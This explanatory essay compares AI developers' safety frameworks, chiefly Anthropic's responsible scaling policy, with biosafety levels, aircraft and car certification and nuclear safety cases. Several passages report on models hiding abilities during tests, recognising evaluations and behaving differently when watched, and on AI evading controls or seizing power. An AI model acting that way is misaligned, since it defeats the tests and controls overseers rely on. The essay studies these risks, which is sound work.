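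Anthropic explained in another footnote that "ASL-N", like "BSL-N", primarily means a set of safety measures, and that "ASL-3 model" was shorthand for a model whose abilities call for ASL-3 measures. This is the correct reading of biosafety levels, but Anthropic attached the footnote to a sentence that defines ASL-2 as a class of models, and its launch post describes every level as a type of system. Biologists classify hazards by risk group and precautions by biosafety level. Anthropic used one term for both, which made it easy to assume that the hazard alone determined the precautions.

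Version 1.0 set a model's level by its most dangerous capabilities, regardless of how people used it. The WHO had moved away from this kind of reasoning in biosafety less than three years earlier. The policy did make some allowance for particular uses. For example, Anthropic might give a few vetted cancer researchers access to biological capabilities that it withheld from the public.

Fixed levels suit a general-purpose model better than they suit a microbe, because a company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot foresee every request and has good reason to prepare for the worst ones. A laboratory manager, by contrast, knows whether a technician is about to stain a slide or grow a culture.

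The analogy also works when a hazard becomes less serious. Anthropic measured danger against what people could already do without advanced AI, so a model might fall from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defenses against biological or cyber attacks improved. A microbe's risk group likewise depends partly on whether a treatment exists.

### How a model differs from a microbe

Anthropic identified a serious weakness in the comparison. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs concerned systems that nobody had built. The company compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". In the launch post, it added that AI would need rapid changes of course, unlike the "relatively stable BSL system". Mann made the same point in June 2024, using smallpox as an example of a pathogen already "out there". His general point holds, although smallpox is an odd example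 because it now survives only in laboratories.

Anthropic wrote safety levels for models that did not yet exist, much as NIH had written its 1976 containment levels for organisms that scientists had yet to make. But NIH officials could draw on long experience with natural microbes, and they could describe their strictest laboratory in detail. Anthropic knew neither the hazards that ASL-4 would cover nor the precautions it would require. Scientists can study an unfamiliar and possibly lethal virus at BSL-4, but Anthropic had no comparable top level for a model it did not understand, so it had to rely on a pause instead.

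Mann named two further differences. Software is easy to copy, while pathogens are physical materials. Microbes copy themselves too, which weakens the contrast, but a thief needs skill and equipment to keep a culture alive, whereas a copied file stays unchanged and its owner may find nothing missing. Running a large model takes expensive computers, which limits how many people could use a stolen one. Still, the SARS outbreak that began in Beijing ended, whereas nobody has a reliable way to find every copy of a stolen model, so Anthropic was right to put so much of its containment effort into preventing theft.

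The other difference he identified was recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Biology has no close parallel, since a virus does not help researchers design a more dangerous one.

Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, also strains the analogy. A frozen microbe gains no new abilities when somebody finds a better way to handle it, but a finished AI model may do much more with a better prompt, new tools or a little extra training, even after tests its developer thought were thorough. Anthropic therefore planned to retest its models every three months and to stop selling a model to new customers if it later passed the tests for the next level.

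The tests of Claude 3 in 2024 show how much doubt this can leave. In one trial, researchers who used the model to answer questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents did no better than those who used Google. Anthropic concluded that the model was below ASL-3. Yet according to Mann, the company also estimated a 30% chance that the model could have met the ASL-3 criteria for autonomous replication with more fine-tuning and better prompts, and the same chance that it could have met at least one of the criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A biosafety officer may also be unsure how dangerous a new strain is, but would rarely have to assign it a level while thinking there was a 30% chance that a different technique would show the level to be too low.

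Anthropic also foresaw that a model at ASL-4 might be aware enough to hide its abilities during a test. Laboratory staff can misidentify a microbe, but not because the microbe is deliberately hiding its traits.

Laboratories keep their microbes away from the public, whereas Anthropic's business is selling the public access to its models. The closest biological equivalent to deployment is the transfer of a dangerous agent between two registered laboratories, which resembles the special access Anthropic proposed for vetted researchers. Biosafety manuals offer no guidance on releasing a hazard to millions of customers. The deployment half of the ASL scheme therefore draws much less on biosafety than the containment half does. When Anthropic addressed its customers in the launch post, it used a different comparison, the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft.

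### The dispute of October 2023

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By October, people who took the risk of AI catastrophe seriously were arguing over whether responsible scaling policies would bring such a pause closer or provide an excuse to avoid one.

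Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made the most confident case for them. In Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore ask developers to write that condition into their policies. He hoped for the following sequence:

1. Developers promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet set safety targets.
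2. The policies openly admit that nobody yet knows which tests could show that a model capable of taking over from humans is safe.
3. Governments turn the voluntary policies into law.
4. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to design those missing tests, and governments make them mandatory.
5. Developers whose models fail the tests have to stop, which gives them a strong reason to put their money into safety research.

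Hubinger thought companies would accept such terms because possible future profits are easier to give up than present ones. Anthropic's launch post fits this view, since the company assured customers that the new policy would not change current uses of Claude.

Siméon Campos replied with a post whose title, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, played on Hubinger's. He argued that the policies omitted basic elements of risk management and painted too reassuring a picture. Version 1.0 gives his criticism some support, because it states how much harm counts as a catastrophe but not what probability of one would be unacceptable. Its thresholds describe what a model can do, and readers have to infer how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, repeated the complaint that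 developers' frameworks often lacked the rigor of other high-risk industries. It proposed an alternative that combines established risk management with newer practices from AI.

Anthropic would have had difficulty meeting this objection in 2023. It acknowledged that experts disagreed about which threats were realistic, which abilities mattered and how to test for them, so any figure for the probability of a catastrophe would have been largely a guess. But a rough figure can be useful if a company shows how it arrived at it, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions. The 30% estimates for Claude 3 suggest that Anthropic was willing to work with such numbers, at least when judging whether a model had reached a threshold.

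Christiano's defense was more qualified than Hubinger's. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. He praised Anthropic for naming concrete test results that would trigger ASL-3, and he thought it well over 90% likely that they would do so before an irreversible catastrophe. But he also wrote that the tests were rough, that nobody had worked out how outsiders could audit the company's security, that ASL-4 needed more detail, and that changes required only publication and the board's approval, without effective independent oversight. His criticism of the company's oversight deserves particular weight because he had advised Anthropic on its tests and was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

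Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had supported the policies but preferred something stronger. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if everyone shared his views, governments would enforce a global pause on AI development, including work on the most useful hardware. Because they did not, he feared that campaigners would get a partial pause, which careless developers could evade while careful ones dropped out. He thought people with very different estimates of the danger could support a conditional promise to stop.

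Much of the disagreement was about how far anyone could trust the tests. Hubinger believed that, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, developers could test reliably for dangerous capabilities, even if they could not yet show that a powerful model was safe. Commenters on *RSPs are pauses done right* answered that testers would need to draw out a model's abilities as skillfully as anyone who might misuse it later. The critics had the stronger argument, since Anthropic itself wrote in version 1.0 that it was not currently possible to establish a true upper limit on what a generative model can do. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies* also worried that developers would train models to seem less dangerous until it was too late to stop them.

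A defender of the open letter also argued, in a reply to Hubinger, that a company deciding for itself when to end a pause would face the same commercial pressure that had driven it to scale. The defender wanted developers to have to prove to an outside body that it was safe to continue. Hubinger, too, wanted governments to impose binding rules, so the two sides differed mainly over what should happen before such rules existed. His opponents wanted developers to stop until then, while he thought voluntary policies were the quickest way to get the rules.

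Critics also objected to the name. Christiano conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it created a 1% risk of human extinction, and he feared the word might give a false sense of security. A participant in the published dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* also worried about the term and saw signs of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone benefits from a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the policies keep AI development safe, and the modest one that they are better than nothing.

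On October 26, 2023, METR revised its explanation after readers worried that it seemed to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation. METR wrote that voluntary commitments will probably be insufficient and that it does not intend them to replace regulation "now or in the future". Christiano and Karnofsky made similar statements that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a different impression in an October 6 podcast that one of Hubinger's commenters quoted. He called an indefinite or fixed-term halt to AI development an extreme position that did not make much sense to him.

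One commenter who later reread Hubinger's post found it mostly reasonable but rejected the title's claim that the policies were "pauses done right". The commenter thought this was untrue of voluntary policies but might be true of policies enforced through international regulation. Another commenter quoted a later interview in which Karnofsky denied that the policies had ever been meant as a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. His account agrees with METR's 2023 text, which allowed a developer to continue if others were racing ahead. It fits less well with Anthropic's version 1.0, which put the commitment to pause in bold type and allowed an exception for a reckless competitor only in an extreme emergency.

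## Pre-release testing compared with the certification of aircraft and cars

In the launch post for its first RSP, Anthropic assured customers that the policy was "analogous to the pre-market testing and safety feature design" of the car and aviation industries. The company wrote that the goal in those industries is to demonstrate rigorously that a product is safe before it reaches the market. The comparison implies more than testing, because people who board an airliner assume that somebody has shown it to be safe and that nobody could have put it into service otherwise.

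### How an airliner gets its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each federal requirement, does the analysis and tests, and submits the results. The FAA then decides whether the design complies. The manufacturer needs a separate approval for its production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

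One of these requirements concerns failures in an aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls and hydraulics. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to meet it. The manufacturer works out what could go wrong with each function and how this would affect the aircraft and the people on board. It then puts each of these "failure conditions" into one of five classes based on how bad the effect would be, and failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

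| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
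| Catastrophic | More than one death, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators derived it while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all the catastrophic system failures of the new aircraft, taken together, to occur less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

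1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

These assumptions were rough, and the FAA says the number is not a target for the accident rate. The agency has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

A manufacturer cannot get approval with a calculated probability alone, and cannot use a low estimate to dismiss a failure that experience indicates can happen. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Designers have to assume that any one part may fail on any flight, so they use backup systems, physical separation, warnings to the crew and regular inspections.

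The FAA expects manufacturers to show that an aircraft is safe mainly through analysis, with ground, flight or simulator tests to confirm the effects of a failure where necessary. Engineers often use a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft goes out of control only if two systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will happen together about once in ten billion hours. Nobody could observe such a rare event in a test, but engineers can measure how often each system fails by running many copies of it or checking the records of earlier aircraft. The estimate can be badly wrong if the failures are not independent, so manufacturers also have to look for events that could disable both systems at once, such as a fire or a repeated maintenance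 error.

### Three billion hours without a failure

A short calculation shows why a manufacturer can't simply fly the aircraft until the numbers are convincing. If a failure occurs at a constant average rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rate × T). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the manufacturer has to test for so long that an aircraft with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure:

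e^(−T/1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 billion hours

One aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342,000 years without a particular failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 would need 342 years. With the same confidence, 5,000 hours of flight tests without the failure would show only that it occurs less than about once in 1,700 hours.

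Software makes the problem harder. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, presents a similar calculation for programs that control aircraft. It uses a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the program would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

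Butler and Finelli also considered whether programmers could remove bugs as they found them and extrapolate the program's reliability from the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six rounds of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Backup copies do not solve the problem either, because software fails from programmers' mistakes in handling particular inputs rather than from wear, and different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on controls over how a company specifies, writes and checks its software. These controls are a reason to trust a program, but they do not measure how often it will fail.

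John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, thinks even the best analysis cannot explain why modern airliners are so safe. Their critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, and no test or model captures everything that can happen in that time. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes this safety to decades of learning from failures. Manufacturers paid for thorough research into accidents and close calls, and they accepted findings that they were at fault. They also kept to a stable basic design, often delaying or rejecting new materials and technologies that promised a commercial advantage.

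If Downer is right, aviation safety depends most on a long service record and a settled design, and AI developers have neither. They compete by replacing their best model as soon as they have a better one. Much of what a developer learns from one model may apply to the next, but the developer can't assume that. Aircraft makers face the same question when they modify an old design, and the FAA expects them to reassess whatever the modification affects. But an AI developer may not know which abilities a new training run has changed until it tests the model again.

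### Who certifies a car

Cars are a weaker precedent for pre-market approval, at least in the United States. Under a 1966 law, the federal government sets safety standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. Manufacturers don't need federal approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys and tests some cars, investigates suspected defects, and can seek fines or order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to fix the defect at its own expense.

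The European Union requires type approval instead. A carmaker submits a new model to a national authority, which relies on tests that an approved technical service performs or witnesses. The company may sell the model only after the authority approves it, and the authority continues to check that newly built cars match the approved model. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each defective vehicle.

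Anthropic's comparison to "the automotive or aviation industry" covers very different kinds of enforcement. Its 2023 policy was closest to the American system for cars, because Anthropic tested its own product and announced the result. But American carmakers certify their cars against a government standard, and false certification is illegal. Anthropic wrote its own standard, and no regulator could order it to recall a model that did not meet it.

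A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, while a carmaker may spend years trying to get every owner to bring in a recalled car. The AI company loses this advantage once other people have copies of the weights, so early checks matter more for a model whose weights may spread than for a car.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft certification depends partly on the manufacturers themselves. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether parts of the design meet its rules. These employees know the design well and can save the agency a great deal of work, but they report to a company that wants the certificate soon.

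This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions, so that the new model would handle like older 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful. The FAA had left much of the review to Boeing, and key officials at the agency did not understand how the system had changed. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

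The principle that no single failure may be catastrophic would have ruled out this design if Boeing had rated the hazard correctly. The standard was public and detailed, but it gave little protection because the company that wanted the certificate also decided which part of the standard applied. AI developers make similar judgments when they decide whether a model has reached a threshold, usually under pressure to release before a competitor. They also lack Boeing's long experience of how its products fail.

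Regulators around the world used their authority to ground the 737 MAX after the second crash, and American airlines could not fly it again until the FAA lifted its order in November 2020. Congress passed a law that year to reform certification. As Congress instructed, the FAA now puts more emphasis on clear documentation of how systems fail and how quickly pilots can respond.

Downer sees a further warning in a January 2024 accident in which a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon, apparently because bolts were missing. Most airliner failures that trace back to the manufacturer have obscure causes that escaped every test. Ordinary inspections should catch missing bolts, so he took the accident as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had declined. He argues that outsiders can never fully audit or enforce the judgments on which very high reliability depends. In his view, external checks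 may be necessary, but they can't replace a company's willingness to make expensive decisions for small improvements in safety.

### When a model passes the test

Developers of early AI models could cite low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities as evidence that the risk was low. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the models were safe. The scores were not strong evidence of danger either, because a model that can answer biology exam questions may still be of little help to someone working in a laboratory. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

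Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer. It had hoped that when a model crossed one, it could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, it added safeguards as a precaution without knowing whether the model needed them, and it acknowledged that this gave it a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the requirements, so it would not get a certificate if its evidence were inconclusive. When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, Anthropic releases the model with stronger safeguards, so the company has to show separately that those safeguards work.

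To get better evidence about biology, Anthropic supported a laboratory trial that measured what people could do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

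The participants worked alone in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Participants with AI also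 generally got further through the procedures, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

When Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. They had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

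Some of the difficulty was in using the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. A novice may not notice such mistakes. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warned that better training or tools might produce a larger effect, and that their result was not an estimate of the worst case. A person with some training in biology might also get more out of the same models.

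This trial gives little support to the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It also provides little evidence about the models that companies were selling when the results appeared in February 2026. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Anthropic cited this delay as one reason its evidence remained ambiguous. Slow studies are practical in aviation because an airliner design stays in service for decades.

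### Products that recognise a test

Pre-release tests are useful only if a product behaves in much the same way after release. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. European authorities had approved these cars before sale, so even an outside body can certify a product that behaves well only when tested. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

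Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

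This does not prove that the models were deliberately deceiving their testers, since a model may also behave differently because an artificial scenario resembles the exercises in its training. Either way, good behavior in a scenario that looks like a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use. Developers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of actual use, much as the researchers did by testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. Neither method works well for a catastrophe, because nobody can safely stage a real one and the records of actual use should not contain one.

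### Engineering without a specification

Certification also assumes that someone can specify what the product should do. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has urged AI safety researchers to adopt the practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out the behavior and acceptable error of AI systems in particular uses.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explained why he disagreed. He had spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood its parts well enough to predict how it would perform. They tested devices mainly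 to check those predictions, so a surprising measurement was useful even if the device had passed.

AI developers have no comparable theory of their products. In the laboratory trial, for example, the planners expected 40% of the people with AI to succeed, but only 5% did. A test score shows how a model performed on one occasion, but without a theory that predicts the score, there is little reason to expect the same result in different conditions.

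Byrnes was mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do most of what people can do. He imagined one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it too could work out what to do when its makers could not tell it. If so, its makers cannot list the correct action for every situation in advance.

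One answer is to specify only what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replied that a capable AI could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it followed to the letter. If developers could make it follow the spirit of the rules, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules. He thinks nobody knows how to ensure either kind of obedience with the confidence that engineers expect. He still considers engineering standards essential for a system that has to work the first time, and he thinks AI companies are far from meeting them.

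His argument is strongest for the future systems he has in mind. One of his readers pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and requests for weapons. Another observed that current models mostly follow them. It is also much easier to specify a model that answers customers' questions about insurance than one that runs an insurance company.

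Byrnes anticipated a more general objection, that developers can learn by trial and error. If AI improves gradually and its early failures are minor, a company can test a system, release it, correct what goes wrong and move on to a slightly more capable one. Downer's history of aviation gives this objection some support, because manufacturers achieved their present reliability both through specifications and by learning from unforeseen failures, including fatal ones.

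Byrnes answered that some conditions will be new no matter how gradually developers proceed. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail on a fast road in cold rain. Similarly, safe tests of an AGI cannot reproduce a world in which millions of copies work without supervision and have a real opportunity to seize power. He compared gradual testing to exploding ever larger nuclear weapons to find out whether one will ignite the atmosphere. The comparison assumes that the dangerous failure comes without earlier warning. AI systems may well give some warning, as they already do by misbehaving in small ways, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it.

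Other readers suggested applying strict engineering to simpler systems around the model. Engineers may not be able to specify everything an AI should do, but they can specify and thoroughly test a switch that cuts the power to its data center. This seems a more practical use of older industries' methods than certifying the model itself, although the switch would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

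Gradual release has one advantage over test flights, which is that it produces data much faster. A popular chatbot may handle three billion messages within days, whereas an airline fleet needs many years to fly three billion hours. If each message were an independent trial and someone noticed every failure, a developer could quickly measure very low failure rates. But a person who gets help with a weapon is unlikely to report it, and months may pass before anything as visible as a crash happens. A low average failure rate among ordinary users is also weak evidence of how the model will respond to determined attackers.

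## 2024: developers adopt the safety case from nuclear power and other regulated industries

Before a British nuclear reactor can run, its operator must write a safety case, an explanation of why the reactor is safe, and the nuclear regulator must accept it. AI developers began to borrow this method in 2024, though no regulator had the job of accepting or rejecting their arguments. They did so partly because a list of test scores doesn't include the reasons those scores should reassure anyone.

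### How a reactor gets permission to run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. An Act of Parliament from that year still governs British nuclear sites. An operator needs a licence for each site, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions, including a duty to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

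A safety case connects claims to evidence through argument. A claim might be that a nuclear reactor will shut down if it loses its normal cooling. The evidence could include test records for the control rods and calculations of how quickly the fuel would heat up. The argument sets out why this evidence is enough to support the claim, and which assumptions it relies on. A large plant needs many such claims, which together support one top claim that the plant is acceptably safe.

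The operator starts the safety case while the plant is still being designed and revises it for construction, first operation, later modifications and dismantling. It reviews the whole case about every ten years. ONR's inspectors look for weaknesses, ask for more evidence, and can withhold permission for the next step if they are not satisfied. They can also order an operator to shut down a plant.

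For example, the safety case for Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, limited the number of cracks in the graphite bricks of the reactor core, because badly distorted bricks could obstruct the control rods. In 2018 the operator, EDF, inspected one of the two reactors during a shutdown and found more cracks than the limit allowed. EDF then had to argue that the reactor could operate safely with more cracks. The reactor stayed off until August 2020, when ONR accepted the revised case and let it run for roughly six more months.

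Safety cases spread to other industries as people lost confidence in fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question whether such rules encouraged companies to examine the safety of their systems thoroughly. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. The method lets a company choose its own precautions, which is useful when a technology is new, but the reviewer has to understand the plant well enough to find what the company's engineers missed.

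### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the British government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct, a risk created by a design flaw that was decades old.

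BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ, a defense technology company, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the beginning that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a matter of documentation. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ failed to check the work properly. In Haddon-Cave's judgment, a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

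Haddon-Cave still wanted the armed forces to use safety cases, but shorter ones, written with the help of people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to encourage authors to look for dangers. The ministry considered and rejected this idea, according to Feakins and colleagues.

The ministry both operated the Nimrod and decided whether its safety case was satisfactory. In 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying more independently. Google's own governance bodies assess the safety cases for its AI models, which puts the company closer to the ministry's position before 2010 than to a nuclear operator's.

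### The first safety cases for AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI. As Feakins and colleagues recount, they introduced the safety case as a method already in use in six British industries. Clymer's group distinguished four kinds of argument that a developer might make about a model:

- It is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls around it would prevent one.
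- It could cause one but can be trusted not to.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first kind suits weak models, and a developer needs the others as its models become more capable.

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a broader account of how companies and regulators could use safety cases. They also pointed to the method's record in nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. In their view, a safety framework alone is no substitute for a safety case, which is about one model in one setting rather than all of a company's frontier models. The safety case has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the developer followed them. A developer that proves its model is below every threshold still has no safety case if it has not explained why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

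Anthropic adopted part of this approach in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024. If the company believed a model was still far enough from a capability threshold, staff had to argue this in a Capability Report. If the model needed stronger safeguards, they had to argue in a Safeguards Report that the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who managed the policy, made the decisions. Anthropic said it had drawn on safety cases from other industries to design this process, and version 3.0 later put even more weight on arguments.

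The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allowed the general release of a model that had reached a critical level only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. In September 2025 Google extended the requirement to some large internal deployments, because a model that can automate AI research may be dangerous before any customer uses it.

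The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also researched safety cases in 2024. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and sketched how a developer could argue that its controls would work even if a model tried to evade them.

### An example, from top claim to evidence

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The version below covers only biological weapons.

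| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Public access, with automated monitoring for misuse. The developer must write a new case once the model's abilities have grown beyond a stated safety margin, for example through better prompts or further training. |
| Top claim | The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
| First supporting claim | Experts have identified the abilities a model would need in order to contribute to such an event. |
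| Evidence | A report on the possible risks and a record of the expert consultation |
| Second supporting claim | The model does not have those abilities and will not gain them within the safety margin. |
| Evidence | Capability tests, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of later improvements |
| Argument | A model without those abilities cannot add much to the risk, even if somebody tries to misuse it. |

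The weakest step is from the second supporting claim to the top claim, because it requires the developer to turn test results into a very small probability. Tests can miss an ability. Assume, for simplicity, that the model adds no risk unless it has the dangerous ability. Then:

yearly risk = chance that the tests missed the ability × yearly chance of catastrophe if the model has it

If the developer is 99% sure that its tests missed nothing, the first factor is 1 in 100, and the second has to be below 1 in 100,000 to keep the product below 1 in 10 million. But a developer that thought the ability was so unlikely to cause a catastrophe would have little reason to test for it. If it puts the second factor at 1 in 100 instead, it has to be 99.999% sure of its tests. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 were far from that standard. The company estimated a 30% chance that better techniques could have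 brought the model up to some of the ASL-3 criteria.

Buhl and colleagues offered their sketch as an illustration and did not claim that it was sound. A real developer would add other arguments, perhaps that its misuse filters work or that laboratory work remains difficult, and would have to support each one. Even so, the sketch is more useful than a bare statement that the model "passed its safety tests", because readers can see exactly which assumption to challenge.

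### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Buhl and colleagues came up with the target of one in ten million as an example. AI developers' frameworks usually don't include such a figure, and its absence had already supported Siméon Campos's criticism of Anthropic's first policy.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large AI companies, took this criticism further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers still judge safety-critical and defense systems against accepted risk thresholds, which Khlaaf and West trace to the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. Governments have not agreed on any such thresholds for AI, and they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own risk tolerances. In their account, these groups justify looser standards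 by citing an arms race and speculative existential dangers. They call this "safety revisionism", the replacement of established safety methods and terms with poorly defined alternatives. Their main fear is that general-purpose AI models will enter military systems under a lower standard than other components must meet.

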